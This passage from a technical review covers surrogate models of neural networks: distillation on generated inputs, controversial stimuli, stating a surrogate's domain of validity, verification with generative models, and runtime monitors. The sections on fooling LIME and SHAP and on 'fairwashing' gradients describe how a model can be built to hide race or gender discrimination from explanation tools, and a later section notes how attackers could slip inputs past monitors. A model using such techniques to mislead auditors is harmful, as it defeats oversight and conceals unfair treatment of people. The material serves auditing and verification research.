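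- One update changed the generator to increase the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions.
- Ten updates changed the student to reduce that divergence on the generated images.

Nothing kept the images realistic. After about a tenth of the training, most of them were fine patterns that meant little to people. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for one pair of networks:

| Model and training | Accuracy on real test images |
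|---|---|
| Student, generated images only | 83.7% |
| Student, distilled with 200 real images per class | 81.3% |
| Student, 5,000 labelled real images per class and no teacher | 91.0% |
| Teacher | 94.7% |

Micaelli and Storkey's student, trained without real images, reached 94.1% accuracy on photographed house numbers, compared with 95.9% for distillation with the full training set. They also report that their student matched the teacher more closely near decision boundaries than a student distilled on real data did.

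A teacher's outputs on unrealistic images can still help a student learn the teacher's task. In an early experiment with handwritten digits, a simple student reached 90% accuracy on real digits after learning to match its teacher on random noise. Plain noise would teach the student much less on CIFAR-10, because networks put most of it in the same class.

The student learned from the teacher's outputs, and training also rewarded it for being most active in the same parts of each image as the teacher. Removing this reward lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average.

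These results are evidence against dismissing all off-manifold behaviour as noise. But the student improved by correcting a very large number of disagreements, so its improvement doesn't show that any particular disagreement has a realistic counterpart. The student also began with no knowledge of the task, whereas a surrogate fitted to real data has already learned much of what it could learn from the generated images.

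In language, disagreements on unrealistic inputs helped only when the researchers restrained the generator. Rashid, Lioutas and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing*, distilled a language model with 340 million parameters into one with 11 million, without the teacher's training data. They used sentences from Wikipedia and text from a generator that looked for disagreements. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

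| Training of the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The task's own data | 75.5% |
| Wikipedia sentences, no generator | 62.5% |
| With a generator kept close to real text | 65.1% |
| With an unrestrained generator | 56.3% |

To restrain the generator, the researchers first trained it to imitate real text, then penalised it for moving too far away while it searched for disagreements. Its output was still nonsense, but it contained a wide variety of words. The unrestrained generator only repeated common tokens, and the student did worse when trained on its output than with no generator.

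The student in the third row saw twice as many examples as the one in the second, because the generated text was added to the Wikipedia sentences. In a fairer comparison, with half as many Wikipedia sentences and an equal amount of generated text, accuracy was 63.8%. The restrained generator therefore gave a small improvement over Wikipedia sentences alone.

Rashid and colleagues think the generated text helped because its sentence pairs rarely shared words. Their method of making pairs from Wikipedia sometimes produced two nearly identical sentences, which could teach the student to rely on word overlap. This suggests that an unrealistic input can still expose a shortcut that matters on real ones. It also suggests that the inputs to a disagreement search should be varied even when they can't be realistic.

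### Images that reverse the ranking

Before the work on controversial sentences, *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) used disagreements between image classifiers to find out which one best matches human vision. Human vision plays the role of the source network in these experiments, and the classifiers are rival surrogates for it.

Their search started from random noise. To find an image that model A calls a 7 and model B calls a 3, it maximised the smallest of four numbers:

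- A's probability that the image contains a 7.
- A's probability that it does not contain a 3.
- B's probability that it contains a 3.
- B's probability that it does not contain a 7.

Because the score is the smallest of the values, an image scores highly only if both models are confident. The search did not require images to be realistic. Thirty people then viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit.

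When two ordinary classifiers disagreed about an image, it usually looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both classifiers. But when an ordinary classifier disagreed with a generative one, which learns what images of each digit look like, people could almost always recognise the image as the digit the generative classifier had chosen. A generative classifier predicted people's ratings best over all the images, but it did worse than the ordinary classifiers on the ordinary digits alone.

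In a second experiment, with small photographs, the best model also depended on which images were used. A hybrid trained both to classify images and to model their distribution did best overall, while an ordinary classifier did best on the natural photographs.

Someone choosing between these models to predict how people label ordinary digits should prefer an ordinary classifier, despite the strange images. If the goal is to learn how people recognise digits, there is reason to consider the strange images too. Golan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates pets from wild animals by traces left by the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. It could match people's answers on ordinary photographs while using a completely different method from theirs.

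### When someone controls the off-manifold behaviour

The mechanism argument uses a network's off-manifold behaviour as evidence about its on-manifold behaviour. That evidence is unreliable if the network's developer has deliberately made the two differ.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how this could hide discrimination. To fit their linear models, LIME and SHAP alter the record in question and use the classifier's responses, but many of the altered records are unrealistic. The researchers built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone but responded to altered records using a harmless column. They tested them on data about criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants:

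| Share of held-out records on which | Defendants | Communities | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranked the harmless column first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first | 84% | 100% | 85% |

The classifiers designed to fool LIME still made the same decisions as the openly biased ones on every held-out record. Those designed to fool SHAP matched the biased ones on 75% to 91% of records.

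The linear models could accurately describe how the classifiers responded to altered records and still be wrong about how the classifiers treated real people. Comparing the linear models with the classifiers on real records should reveal this error, which tests on altered records alone would miss. The deception also depends on distinguishing altered records from real ones. When Slack and colleagues used less accurate detectors on the defendant data, both explanation methods identified race as the most important column. More realistic alterations should make this kind of bias harder to hide.

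Explanations based on gradients have a related weakness. A gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in each input, and so amounts to a linear surrogate around one point. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that for any classifier there is another with identical outputs everywhere on the data manifold, but with gradients close to almost any target someone chooses. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input space has D, and the gradients have been suitably rescaled, the mean squared difference from the target is at most

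d / D.

When inputs of 10,000 numbers lie on a 100-dimensional manifold, the manifold has 1% as many dimensions as the input space. Real data determine how the output changes along the manifold but not in the other 9,900 directions.

They illustrate this with a bank whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Suppose tax is always 40% of income. The bank can add tax as a column and then add a large multiple of (0.4 × income − tax) to the model's score. The added term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but income and tax now have such large weights that gender looks unimportant.

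Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold. A real applicant who earns one more unit also pays 0.4 more in tax. The large effects of these two changes cancel, leaving the original 0.1, so gender again has by far the greatest influence.

In Olah's toy model, comparing Jacobians in all directions helped remove a false mechanism, but here a surrogate that matched the bank's model in all directions would reproduce the disguise. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer could compute both the full gradient and the part along the manifold, and investigate if the two lead to very different explanations of the model.

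### Which disagreements refute which claims?

The scope argument is sound for a claim about ordinary use, and the mechanism argument is stronger for a claim about how the network works. For a claim about an adversary, the relevant inputs are those the adversary can produce, whether or not they are realistic. Anyone can type a garbled prompt into a chatbot, so a disagreement on one counts even if no ordinary user would write it. But someone who can only put stickers on a road sign can't set each pixel in a car's camera image, so a disagreement that requires setting individual pixels doesn't count against a claim about sticker attacks.

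A disagreement that doesn't refute a claim can still help a tester find one that does. In the transcoder example, (2, 2, 2) is outside the training distribution, but a tester who traced the disagreement to the memorising feature could look for ordinary inputs that also involve the first three entries. A large disagreement on one of those inputs would refute a claim about the worst case in use.

For each claim in the table, the tester needs to state in advance how large a disagreement is acceptable:

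| Claim about the surrogate | What refutes it | Role of an off-manifold disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the network on average in use | Disagreements on a representative sample that are frequent or large enough to break the stated average | None, unless such inputs turn out to occur in use |
| It stays within a stated margin in the worst case in use | One larger disagreement on any input that could occur in use, however rare | A lead towards a realistic input with the same cause |
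| It stays within that margin when an adversary chooses the input | One larger disagreement on any input the adversary could submit | Refutes the claim if the adversary could submit the input |
| It uses the same mechanism as the network | A disagreement, on inputs the claim covers, too large to be approximation error, or a wrong prediction about an internal change | Refutes the claim if it covers such inputs, and otherwise gives a reason to test the mechanism directly |

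## How can a surrogate's domain of validity be stated and checked?

Whether a disagreement refutes a claim depends on which inputs the claim covers, so someone has to specify them before the search starts. Those inputs are the surrogate's domain of validity. A claim that a tester can check needs five things:

- the domain, as a set of inputs or a probability distribution over inputs
- the measure of disagreement
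- the tolerance, which is the largest disagreement the claim allows
- whether the tolerance applies to the average or to every input
- what to do with an input outside the domain

"The tree has 87% fidelity" gives a number and hints at a measure, but leaves out the rest.

### A claim for one decision tree

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes from a control policy for cart-pole, a simple task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The tree chose the same direction as the policy in 86.8% of test cases. In the longer version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues list 100 test cases for this task. If 87 of 100 independent cases agree, the true rate is at least about 80%, with 95% confidence. If the test states came from separate runs, a claim for this tree could read:

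> The tree picks the same direction as the policy at least 80% of the time on average in states that the policy reaches while balancing the pole from its usual starting positions. This estimate has 95% confidence and is based on 100 states from separate runs. It does not support using the tree to explain or predict the policy's choice in any other state.

Separate runs matter because two states a moment apart in the same run are almost the same test.

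The claim covers states that the policy reaches, but a tree that controls the cart will reach others. Bastani and colleagues also built a tree with CART, a standard algorithm, and it agreed with the policy 83.8% of the time, three percentage points less often than their own tree. But when each tree controlled the cart, the CART tree earned a reward of 35.6, compared with 190.0 for their own tree and 200.0 for the policy. The CART tree's mistakes probably took the cart into states the policy rarely visits, where the tree made more mistakes. An agreement rate measured on the states the policy reaches is therefore poor evidence that a tree can replace the policy.

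A smaller tree, with seven nodes, moves the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. This rule treats left and right differently. Bastani and colleagues traced the difference to the cart's initial movement to the left, which meant that states with the cart moving right were relatively unexplored. The domain should exclude those states until someone has tested the tree on them.

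### One score for several domains

If a claim doesn't name a domain, readers may assume that its score applies wherever people use the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how wrong this can be with data on Californian house prices. He trained a small network on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. His measure of fidelity was

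R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − s(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where E is the average and Var the variance. A score of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the network's predictions exactly. He then tested both models on the homes with the lowest and highest incomes:

| Incomes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error on real prices | Surrogate's error on real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
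| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Quoting 0.65 for the whole state would be badly wrong for low-income homes. Both ends of the income range were outside the training data, but fidelity fell only at the low end. The limits of the training data are therefore only a guess at the limits of the domain, and a tester has to measure fidelity both inside and outside them.

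Eshbaugh attributes the fall to the network behaving less linearly at low incomes. Part of it may instead come from how R² is calculated, which is one minus the average squared gap divided by the variance of the network's predictions. An average squared gap of 0.35 gives a score of 0.65 if the variance is 1, but 0.29 if the variance is 0.49. A tolerance in dollars would avoid this problem.

Eshbaugh's main point is that a surrogate's fidelity to the network is different from its accuracy. At high incomes, the surrogate predicted real prices better than the network did, but it matched the network no better than at middle incomes.

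### A distribution fitted to data

One way to write the domain is to fit a probability distribution to the data. Bastani and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians,

p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ),

which treats the data as a set of clusters. Cluster j has weight φⱼ, and within it each column i follows a normal curve N with mean μⱼᵢ and spread σⱼᵢ, independently of the other columns.

The independence makes it easy to sample inputs for a given branch of the tree. Suppose a branch applies only to patients who are over 50 and take fewer than three medicines. The algorithm calculates how much of each cluster meets these conditions and picks a cluster in proportion. It then draws each column from that cluster's normal curve, cut off at the branch's limits. An older method sampled from the whole distribution and discarded inputs that failed the conditions, so it had few left for the deeper branches.

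Bastani and colleagues used a new method and an old one to extract ten trees each from the same model of diabetes risk. With 20,000 samples, pairs of trees shared 67% of their nodes under the new method and 25% under the old one. Even under the new method, a third of the nodes differed between extractions, so a claim should name the particular tree it describes.

A fitted mixture distribution can supply any number of test inputs. With 100,000 samples, the standard error of an agreement rate near 87% is only about 0.1 percentage points. But that rate would measure agreement on samples from the mixture, which may be a poor model of real patients. The diabetes data had 384 columns and only 404 training patients. Because the mixture treats columns as independent within each cluster, a sample could combine a pregnancy code with an age of 80. A claim could include both this rate and fidelity on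 held-out records, since a large gap between them could indicate that the mixture models patients poorly.

A normal curve never reaches zero, so the mixture gives every input some density and doesn't define where the domain ends. A claim about an average doesn't need a cut-off, but a worst-case claim does. The convergence proof doesn't provide a tolerance either, because a seven-node tree can match the tree that unlimited samples would produce and still often disagree with the network.

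### A list of test prompts

For language models, a distribution over all possible text is hard to write down, and a list of prompts is simpler. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, used one to test how closely a small language model, the student, imitates a larger teacher. The definition behind the test is a guessing game:

1. A hidden coin toss decides whether the teacher or the student will answer.
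2. An adversary sends at most q prompts and reads the answers, using no more than a fixed amount of computation, t.
3. The adversary guesses which model answered.

The adversary's advantage is how far its chance of guessing correctly is from ½. The student is (ε, q, t, A)-indistinguishable from the teacher if no adversary in a class A has an advantage above ε on the stated distribution of prompts. The claim has a domain (the prompt distribution), a measure (the advantage) and a tolerance (ε), and it covers the worst case over adversaries in A.

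The list contained 5,000 prompts written from templates, in ten categories that included coding, summarising, ambiguous requests and safety-related questions. Hasan used 4,000 to fine-tune the students on their teachers' answers and 1,000 for testing. The teachers were Qwen and Llama models with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 0.5 and 1 billion. The adversaries were two trained classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and a language model that acted as a judge:

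| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| DistilBERT's advantage | 0.278 | 0.098 | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| RoBERTa's advantage | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.157 | 0.001 |
| Judge's advantage | 0.158 | 0.081 | not tested | not tested |

After fine-tuning, RoBERTa did no better than guessing on the Llama pair, while DistilBERT still had a small advantage. A low advantage may therefore mean only that the adversary is weak. The definition covers every adversary in the class, but an experiment can measure only the ones tried, so the best measured advantage is a lower bound. The results apply to these prompts, models and adversaries, and Hasan does not claim that any student is equivalent to its teacher in general. The prompts aren't meant to represent natural use.

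The judge's figures also need careful interpretation. The judge had to pick the teacher's answer from each pair, and Hasan counted only pairs on which it picked the same answer again when their order was swapped. For the fine-tuned student, 53.4% of pairs met this condition, compared with about half expected from a judge choosing at random.

An interpretable surrogate needs a different measure, because two models can be hard to tell apart and still disagree often. Suppose the teacher answers a difficult multiple-choice question with B and the student answers with C. An adversary that doesn't know the teacher's answer learns little from C about which model produced it. A surrogate is supposed to give the same answer as its network, so the claim should be based on comparing their outputs on each prompt.

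Hasan also tested whether training on the prompts where student and teacher disagree most improves the student. With 2,000 prompts, the similarity score was 0.8515 for prompts chosen this way and 0.8533 for a random selection balanced across categories. This difference is too small to show that either method is better, because scores ranged from 0.8597 to 0.8625 with 4,000 prompts, when every method should have selected the whole training set. Hasan suggests that selecting by disagreement may concentrate on outliers and cover fewer kinds of prompt.

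### A region that a verifier can handle

A verifier has to account for every input in the domain, so it needs a region with definite edges. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, published in 2021, use a generative model to define one. They attach the decoder of a VAE to the front of the network, which gives the verifier one longer network whose input is a latent code z. They then limit each number in z to between −c and c. Applied to a surrogate, the property to prove would be

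D(f(G(z)), s(G(z))) ≤ τ for every z in [−c, c]ᵈ,

where G is the decoder, d the number of latent values and τ the tolerance. Toledo and colleagues checked single networks and did not test a surrogate.

One of Toledo and colleagues' 20 properties for a clothing classifier was that if its top choice is "sneaker", it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". They looked for counterexamples with four search tools and three verifiers. Without the decoder, the search tools returned what looked like random noise, and the verifiers returned blocks of similar pixels with little recognisable pattern. With the decoder, most counterexamples somewhat resembled boots, trousers or sandals. They also scored each image by how well a larger VAE could reconstruct it. The median score was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. The median with the decoder was higher than the median for real test images, which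 suggests that the score favours simple pictures.

With the decoder, one verifier also proved 25 cases, whereas no verifier proved any without it. Some properties must be counted more than once, since there were only 20, each run five times. The decoder had only two latent values, so the proofs cover only a two-dimensional surface in the space of images. Nearly all real photographs of shoes lie at least slightly off that surface, so the proofs don't apply to them.

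As with a perturbation ball, a proof can still hold if the region includes some unrealistic inputs, but it doesn't cover realistic inputs outside the region. A small VAE can therefore work fairly well for a search and still be useless for a proof. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs need a generative model that represents the real data faithfully.

Whether a property holds on realistic images can also depend on the generator. For a network that steers a drone, a search over all images found violations of all ten properties, on images that looked like noise. Restricted to a VAE's outputs, the search found violations of six, on blurry images with roads, trees and horizons. Restricted to a GAN's outputs, it found violations of only two, on sharper images with fewer recognisable road features. Anyone who claims that a property holds on realistic images therefore has to specify the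 generator.

The number c doesn't describe the region well by itself either. If the latent values are independent and standard normal, limiting each to between −3 and 3 keeps 99.5% of samples when there are two values, but only 25% when there are 512. The corners of the 512-value box are also about 68 from the centre, while a typical sample is about 23 from it.

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, define the region by probability instead. They use a flow, which is a generative model that also runs backwards, so every image has exactly one latent code and the model can compute its density. A typical layer splits its input into two parts and computes

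y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁),

where m is a small network. Subtracting m(x₁) reverses the step. This kind of layer doesn't stretch or compress space, and the other layers do so by the same factor everywhere. The images above a given density are therefore exactly those whose codes are above a corresponding density. For a suitable latent distribution, such as the Laplace distribution, those codes satisfy

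Σ |zᵢ| ≤ r,

which verifiers can handle because it amounts to a set of linear limits. The tester chooses r so that the region holds a chosen share of the probability, such as 99%.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits of 10 × 10 pixels, using a verifier to search for images that a classifier labels 7 or 8 with low confidence. The verifier returned noise without the flow, and images that resemble a 7 and an 8 with it. However, the region held only the densest 1% of the flow's probability, so even a complete proof over it would cover about one in 100 of the flow's samples, and those would tend to be plain images.

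Abu Zaid and colleagues also report that the counterexamples verifiers return tend to be extreme points of the region, which often decode to images unlike the data. For 100 standard Laplace values, the region containing the densest 1% of the probability has r of about 78. It includes a code with one value at 78 and 99 zeros, although the largest value in an ordinary sample is about 5. A latent distribution concentrated nearer the centre gave better images, but Abu Zaid and colleagues say that calibrating such regions is still an open problem.

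### Refusing inputs outside the domain

A claim limited to a domain gives no protection against inputs outside it. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, include monitoring during operation among the criteria for safe systems and argue for analysing the whole system as well as the learned component. A monitor that checks each input and rejects those outside the domain turns a claim about the surrogate into a claim about the system. For every input, either the system refuses to act or the network's output differs from the surrogate's by no more than the tolerance.

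This works only if the monitor controls the source network. If the monitor only hides the surrogate's explanation of a strange input, the network still acts on that input.

For a claim about an average, the quantity to control is

Σ P(x) · [s(x) ≠ f(x)], with the sum running over all inputs x,

where the bracket is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they don't. P(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x arrives in use. Bensalem and colleagues use the same formula for a network's errors, with the correct answer in place of the surrogate's.

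An imperfect monitor may be good enough in ordinary use. Suppose that 1% of a million inputs are outside the domain, and the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. Only 500 of the roughly 970,000 inputs it accepts are outside the domain, which barely changes the average. The bigger problem is that it rejects 19,800 inputs inside the domain. But an attacker who tries outside inputs at random would get one accepted after about 20 attempts, and a deliberate search could be faster.

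Real error rates can be much higher than 5%. The two autoencoder checks that Riccio and Tonella tested accepted more than half of the images that people had judged invalid. The more accurate method from Ghobari and colleagues needs the original of each altered image, which a running system usually doesn't have.

A tester should therefore attack the monitor and the surrogate together, by running a constrained search with the acceptable set R defined as all inputs the monitor accepts.

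The risk from accepting a strange input depends on the evidence for the claim. If the evidence is a random sample, the claim holds only while accepted inputs keep arriving in roughly the sampled proportions, which an attacker can change. If a verifier has proved agreement for everything the monitor accepts, getting a strange image past the monitor doesn't help an attacker, because the proof covers that image too. A flow suits proof-based checking because the monitor can compute an image's code and check whether Σ |zᵢ| ≤ r, the same condition that defines the region for the verifier. A small VAE is unsuitable because its decoder can reproduce almost no real image exactly.

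If the surrogate takes little compute to run, the system does not need to judge whether an input is realistic. It can run both models on every input and act only when their outputs differ by no more than the tolerance. The claim then holds for every input on which the system acts, including inputs found by deliberate search. For example, the seven-node cart-pole tree never moves the cart right when the pole's angle is below −0.071, so a system that acts only when the tree and the policy agree never does so either.

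This check can block many outputs. The 31-node tree would block about 13% of the policy's moves, and a controller that stops that often may drop the pole. For language models, the check usually blocks too much to be practical. If a surrogate's top token differs from the network's 9.2% of the time and the differences are independent, only about one 100-token answer in 16,000 would pass. Agreement on outputs also doesn't show that the two models compute them in the same way, so the check can't support a claim about mechanism.
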